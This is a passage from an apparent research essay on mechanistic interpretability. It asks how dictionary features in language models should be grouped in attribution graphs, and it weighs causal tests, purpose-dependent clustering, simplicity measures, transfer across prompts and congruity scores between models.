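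Removing the feature therefore has no effect on the second input. But when Bal forced one of these features to a negative value, the network's output for the second input rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. The feature would therefore appear irrelevant to this input in a removal test but appear to control its output in an amplification test. Both results are accurate, but neither alone shows that the dictionary uses this feature to represent the input.

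An attribution graph includes only active features, so it would omit this feature when the second input is present. Researchers who pick features by their directions and then amplify them are more likely to be misled, because a successful intervention could make an inactive feature look like part of the normal computation.

The five cases come from a single run, and Bal tested features one at a time, not in groups. In GPT-2 Small, where the true directions are unknown, Bal estimated them from example prompts for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even with a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven features never activated. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

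## Does the right grouping depend on the question being asked?

Jonas and Kording could check their results on the processor because engineers agree on how to describe it. But even a processor can be divided in more than one useful way. Grouping its transistors into logic gates helps explain how it adds two numbers, while grouping them by position helps explain why one corner overheats. If features are like transistors in this respect, there may be no single correct grouping of the Dallas features, and how useful a grouping is will depend on the question.

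### Groups for a purpose

von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing why the user wants one and what they will do with it. They consider the search for an optimal all-purpose algorithm hopeless. Instead, they propose sorting clustering problems by use and developing separate ways to evaluate the results for different uses.

In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) argues that the purpose of a clustering matters even when the aim is to discover real structure. Marx divided society by who owns the means of production, but one can also divide it by occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact. These divisions group people differently, and each follows real differences between them. The choice of measurements determines which classes a clustering method can find.

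More data wouldn't remove that choice. Biologists often define a species by interbreeding but usually have only genetic data, so they must decide how much genetic similarity to expect within a species. They must also decide whether to look for species, subspecies or families. Hennig concludes that researchers have to define what counts as real before they can use data to find it.

Features can also matter for one question and not for another. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares two kinds of attribution graph. The usual kind traces the features behind the next token, and the other traces those behind the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations along one direction. Removing the features that mattered for the next token changed that token in 92 to 100 percent of cases but had almost no effect on the probe's score. Removing the features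 that mattered for the probe lowered its score but left the text mostly unchanged. A diagram of how the model produces its answer could therefore rightly omit a feature that is essential to a diagram of what the model represents.

### What a purpose can't change

A realist can accept all this and still insist that the model's causal organisation limits which groupings are acceptable. In the earlier example with y = 3a + b, a reader might prefer a diagram in which y depends only on the total a + b, but y still falls when someone lowers a and raises b by the same amount, which leaves the total unchanged. The purpose determines which outputs, interventions and errors matter, but once these are chosen, only the model determines whether the diagram predicts correctly.

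Realists also argue that researchers' own purposes favour real groupings. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers almost never want to explain one fixed list of behaviours. They see a small sample of what a model does and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. A grouping tailored to one question may be useless for the next, while one that follows the parts the model actually uses could help with questions nobody has asked yet. Hennig concedes a similar point, that a real grouping in the data will also serve many practical aims well.

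The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Hennig adopts the philosopher Hasok Chang's definition of reality as whatever is not subject to one's will, which means that people can't group things however they like. Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations suit the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them. The remaining question is how much freedom the model leaves in choosing a grouping, and it can leave quite a lot. Causal tests can rule out many groupings but will rarely leave just one. For example, twelve Texas features that matter only through their total can form either one group or two.

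### Different levels and real conflicts

Two different groupings may simply describe the model at different levels of detail. Suppose an invented model has features t, l and o for Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma, and computes two scores:

"South" = t + l + o

"Austin" = 3t

On the Dallas prompt, t is 4 and the other two are 0. A researcher sets t to 0 and l to 4:

| | "South" | "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
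| Before the intervention | 4 | 12 |
| Prediction with one "southern states" group, using its total | 4 | None |
| Prediction with a separate group for each state | 4 | 0 |
| Actual result | 4 | 0 |

Both diagrams are right, and a tree of groups could contain both. The coarser diagram is right only because it makes no prediction about "Austin". If it had an arrow from "southern states" to "Austin", it would wrongly predict that the score stays at 12, because the group's total hasn't changed. Nested groups can therefore still conflict if the larger one is used to predict an effect that depends on its individual members.

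Groupings that cut across each other are more likely to conflict. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, their causes and effects put A with B, while the passages that activate them put A with C. Their effects on the answer were

"Austin" = 4A + 4B − 3C

Suppose both diagrams define each group's value as the total of its members, and a researcher lowers A by 1 and raises C by 1. In the diagram that joins A and C, neither group's value changes, so that diagram predicts no change in the score. The diagram that joins A and B predicts a fall of 7. The score does fall by 7, so the first prediction is wrong whatever the researcher's purpose.

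The mistake, though, is in the value map, not in the choice of members. If the group of A and C had the value 4A − 3C, its diagram would also predict a fall of 7. The total could also be correct for a different output. If the model scores "Cowboys" as 2A + 2C when asked about the Dallas football team, then A + C is the right value for that question. Both groupings could then be valid, just as people can be sorted into social classes by wealth or by education. But a single diagram that used totals for both questions would have to keep all three features separate.

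*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. If the mechanisms really are inconsistent, researchers should look for an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, rather than conclude that each explanation suits its own purpose.

### What a group for one prompt claims

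A group can also be right for one prompt and wrong for another. The feature that is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan" is in the Jordan group because of only one of its meanings. Suppose the group's value is this feature's activation, s, plus the total activation of the others, j. On the Jordan prompt, j is 6 and s is 2, so the value is 8. On a business report about synergy that never mentions Jordan, j is 0 and s is 5, so the value is still 5.

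If researchers use the diagram to claim that this group represents Michael Jordan everywhere, the business report refutes them. If they claim only that these features worked together on one prompt, the report is irrelevant, but they then can't use the diagram to predict anything about other text. Most researchers presumably mean something in between, such as that the features work together on questions about athletes. They should state the range of prompts they mean, because it determines which tests count against the group.

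The group's effects may also be more consistent across contexts than what it represents. A dictionary feature writes in the same directions whenever it is active, so the "synergy" feature might push slightly towards "basketball" even in the business report. Later layers could therefore still respond to the group as one unit on text that its name doesn't describe. But they might respond differently in the new context, so this needs testing.

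It is hard to guess how varied prompts can be before a single circuit stops working for all of them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided tasks into variants, for example by changing the number of people in the sentences about Mary and John. It searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from each variant and tested it on 200 prompts from the others. Circuits often failed on other variants. In all three models tested, some pairs of Mary and John variants had circuits that each failed on the other variant's prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt of this task and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format.

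Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In Makou and colleagues' copying experiment, circuits with different connections worked on each other's inputs, so the differences came from the search that found them. On the Mary and John task, the circuits did not transfer, which is better evidence of a real difference in mechanism.

Other components keep their role across different prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that give an instruction. Some attention heads were active in both cases and produced the same outputs. A group of features might be just as general, but we can't tell this from its behaviour on one prompt.

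### Choosing by simplicity

Simplicity seems a natural way to choose between groupings that pass the same causal tests, though a simpler grouping can capture less of the prompt's influence on the output. For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo report that 30 percent of the influence of the prompt's tokens on the output flows through the 21 features in the human grouping, compared with 53 percent for the 458 features in their automatic one. Choosing between the two means deciding whether the extra coverage justifies using 437 more features.

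Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, conciseness is the length of its description in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Suppose later layers use twelve Texas features, four with a weight of 1, four with a weight of 2 and four with a weight of 3. We could draw one group whose value is the weighted sum, or three groups whose values are plain totals. If it takes 10 bits to write down a weight, the measures give these results:

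| Measure | One group | Three groups | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | 1 entity | 3 entities | One group |
| Conciseness, with every weight written out | 12 weights, 120 bits | 3 weights and 12 memberships, about 49 bits | Three groups |
| Complexity | About 49 bits | About 49 bits | Neither |

The last row is a tie because the single group has only three different weights, which a short program could exploit. Both diagrams make the same predictions about later layers, so no experiment on those layers can determine which measure to use.

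Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length, rather than by the number of active features, helps avoid unwanted feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

They also propose a test of whether an explanation is "hard to vary". An explanation E passes if small edits can't improve

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. For a grouping, an obvious edit is to move one feature to another group. If moving the Texas law feature out of the Texas group lowers the score, there is a reason to keep it there. If the score stays the same, the data don't support that part of the boundary. This would be a useful check on swap tests, which often give the same result wherever the boundary lies. It still depends on the chosen measure of complexity, and a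 grouping can beat all its near neighbours while a very different one beats it.

A simple explanation may also be slightly wrong. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception would fit perfectly, but the simple one lets us treat the exception as a mistake. They suggest that simple algorithms may predict new behaviour better, because learning also tends to favour compact, general solutions. This is reasonable, but a network could have learned the exception as part of its method.

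### Choosing by transfer and prediction

Success on new prompts is a more direct test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this fruitfulness and define it as the probability that an explanation assigns to data that was unavailable when the explanation was formed. They judge that circuit research does poorly on this measure and rarely explains several behaviours with the same parts. Geiger and colleagues cite a more encouraging example, in which locating a model's causal variables helped predict its behaviour on variants of a task. For instance, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

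A group can transfer well because it is too general to explain any particular behavior. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent within a task, but removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent. A "Texas" group that improves answers to every question about Texas should therefore also have little effect on questions about France. Researchers have to choose both sets of questions, and the data don't determine which prompts should count as the same task.

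Usefulness for prediction depends even more on the user. Birardi and Paulo noticed that the best combination of groups to change in a swap depended largely on the target state, and that the same combination often worked from many starting states. Someone who wants to redirect answers could learn the combination for Minnesota from a few swaps and reuse it for other starting states. That person needs a grouping that makes this pattern easy to find, even if another grouping shows more clearly how the model gets from city to state. An auditor looking for a hidden intermediate step might well prefer the clearer one.

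### Comparing interpretations without describing them

Some of these choices may matter less than they seem, because two different diagrams could be equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If diagrams describe only how later layers use twelve Texas features, a diagram with one group of twelve is equivalent to one with two equally weighted groups of six. Diagrams based on a + b and 3a + b are not equivalent, because some networks fit only one.

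This definition also makes it possible to ask whether two models work in the same way without first describing how either works. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other model, where "close" means that a linear map can turn one into the other with little error. If the two models share an interpretation, each should win about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

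congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each of the n rounds has one comparison starting from each model, and s is the number of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer. Congruity is 1 if this happens half the time (s = n) and 0 if it always happens (s = 2n).

They tested the score on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sort the list and two count its entries, and each had 100 variants. Congruity was high between variants of the same method and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On the task with Mary and John, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

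The method can't replace a causal test of a particular grouping. To make the variants, someone must already know which parts of the model don't matter, and an error there could make two different mechanisms look alike. Someone must also choose the level of detail and the set of permitted maps that the definition requires. If an interpretation records only inputs and outputs and any map is allowed, all networks that give the same answers count as equivalent. At the other extreme, if it records every activation and allows only one map, a network is equivalent only to itself.

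Any grouping requires choosing a level of detail, as the hand-written methods show. Different sorting methods had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other, far above their score with the counting methods but well short of 1. Someone asking whether the network sorts or counts can treat the four sorting methods as one, but predicting what happens when a particular sorting step fails probably requires keeping them separate.
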